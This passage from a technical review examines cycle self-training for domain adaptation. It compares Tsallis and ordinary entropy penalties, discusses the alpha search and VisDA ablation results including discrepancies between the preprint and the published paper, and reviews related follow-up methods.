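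$$S_\alpha(p)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\Big(1-\sum_k p_k^\alpha\Big).$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, it becomes ordinary entropy. At $\alpha=2$ it equals $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, the Gini impurity. The table compares the two for a two-class prediction. The "push" is how fast the penalty falls as the leading class's score rises.

| Probability of the leading class | Ordinary entropy | Push | Tsallis, $\alpha=2$ | Push |
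|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.097 | 0.480 | 0.096 |
| 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.198 | 0.180 | 0.144 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.045 | 0.020 | 0.019 |

Ordinary entropy and Tsallis entropy push a nearly undecided prediction toward certainty equally hard, but at a probability of 0.99, ordinary entropy pushes more than twice as hard. With a larger $\alpha$, training can therefore leave more predictions less than certain, and later updates can more easily reverse the wrong ones. On Office-Home, Liu and colleagues found that the highest softmax value was usually close to 1 with ordinary entropy, while Tsallis entropy left the top two values closer together for many images. Both penalties still favour the class with the highest probability, so Tsallis entropy slows the reinforcement of wrong labels but doesn't reverse it.

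The method chooses $\alpha$ with the same source test. At the start of each epoch, it tries eleven values from 1.0 to 2.0:

1. Train a temporary source head on the source labels and the Tsallis penalty with that $\alpha$.
2. Label the target with it, and fit a target head to those labels.
3. Keep the $\alpha$ whose target head has the lowest loss on the source.

Only the heads need retraining, so the search takes little compute. The chosen $\alpha$ fell during training, more slowly when the domains looked less alike. This fits the idea that a larger shift needs a milder penalty. However, the search can't detect errors that pass the source test.

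### What the ablation separates

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the method on VisDA-2017 with a ResNet-50. The preprint and the published paper give different results, so the table lists both. "Distance" means total variation distance.

| Method | Preprint: accuracy | Distance | Published: accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 64.9% | 0.26 | 74.5% | 0.22 |
| FixMatch with Tsallis | 73.4% | 0.18 | 76.3% | 0.15 |
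| Cycle alone | 70.1% | 0.16 | 72.0% | 0.16 |
| Cycle with ordinary entropy | 74.5% | 0.20 | 76.2% | 0.20 |
| Cycle with Tsallis | 77.5% | 0.12 | 79.9% | 0.12 |

The published paper averages accuracy over classes, which may explain part of the difference. Averaging can't explain why FixMatch's distance also changed, so at least that baseline probably comes from a new run. In the preprint, the full method leads FixMatch by 5.2 points according to the text but by 12.6 points according to the table. The 5.2-point figure matches the lead of the cycle alone.

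Without an entropy term, the cycle is 5.2 points more accurate than FixMatch in the preprint but 2.5 points less accurate in the published paper. In both versions, the cycle lowers the skew, and adding it to a Tsallis penalty improves both accuracy and skew. However, replacing FixMatch with the cycle does more than add the source test, because it also removes FixMatch's confidence threshold and heavily altered copies of the images. Adding the cycle to FixMatch would have been a cleaner test.

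Ordinary entropy raised the cycle's accuracy by more than four points in both versions, but also raised the distance from 0.16 to 0.20. Tsallis entropy improved accuracy further and cut the distance to 0.12. This is the clearest evidence that the form of the penalty affects class skew. The ablation has no version with a fixed $\alpha$, so it can't show how much the search contributes.

A distance of 0.12 still means that at least 12% of the labels are wrong. In the preprint, the error rate fell from 35.1% with FixMatch to 22.5% with the full method, a drop of 12.6 points, while the distance fell by 14 points. Lower skew could therefore account for the whole gain. The distance kept falling along with the error rate during training with the full method, but it stayed at 0.26 under standard self-training.

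The method helped on VisDA even though the class ratios there differ between source and target, which violates the theorem's assumptions. On the 40 DomainNet classes that Tan and colleagues had used, with their natural frequencies, its average accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 75.9% for COAL and 67.9% for FixMatch. Those frequencies differ only moderately between domains, and neither version of the paper includes a test with a severe change.

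Cycle self-training averaged 73.0% on Office-Home in the published paper, slightly above the 72.2% for SENTRY, which balances the target by predicted class. But SENTRY was better by 2.8 to 6.6 points on all three transfers into clip art.

### Later uses of the two parts

*Learning Transferable Conceptual Prototypes for Interpretable Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023), which adopts the Tsallis penalty, lists cycle self-training at 80.6% and 86.5% on VisDA for two network sizes. In the published cycle self-training paper, those scores belong to a version with an additional regularizer that makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the weights. Without the regularizer, the method scored 79.9% and 84.8%.

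A second head can also isolate pseudo-label errors instead of detecting them. *Dual Classification Head Self-training Network for Cross-scene Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2025) describes debiased self-training, a 2022 method by Chen, Jiang and colleagues that trains a separate head on the pseudo-labels. The main head produces those labels but doesn't learn from them, so their errors can't directly change its weights. The errors could still affect the main head through any features the two heads share.

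In *Adaptive Debiasing Tsallis Entropy for Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use Tsallis entropy with CLIP and argue that parameter values above 1 can worsen class bias, while values between 0 and 1 reduce it. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, search only from 1 to 2. Unlike Liu and colleagues, however, Wu and colleagues don't train on the entropy. They make 64 altered copies of each test image, keep the 10% with the lowest entropy and average the predictions for those copies.

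For this ranking, the parameter sets how much unlikely classes count. A class with a probability of 0.01 adds 0.046 to ordinary entropy. It adds 0.010 when the parameter is 2 and 0.18 when it is 0.5. Low values therefore give more weight to classes whose probability CLIP underestimates. Wu and colleagues estimate CLIP's bias from its recent pseudo-labels and give each class its own parameter between 0.01 and 0.9.

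With class scores adjusted the same way in each case, accuracy on ImageNet was 71.0% with ordinary entropy, 71.6% with one fixed Tsallis parameter and 71.8% with a parameter for each class. Replacing ordinary entropy therefore accounted for 0.6 of the 0.8 points gained. For the 50 classes CLIP handled worst, the full method raised average confidence from 0.15 to 0.36. Wu and colleagues don't report predicted class ratios, so this increase could mean either less skew or more false predictions of those classes.
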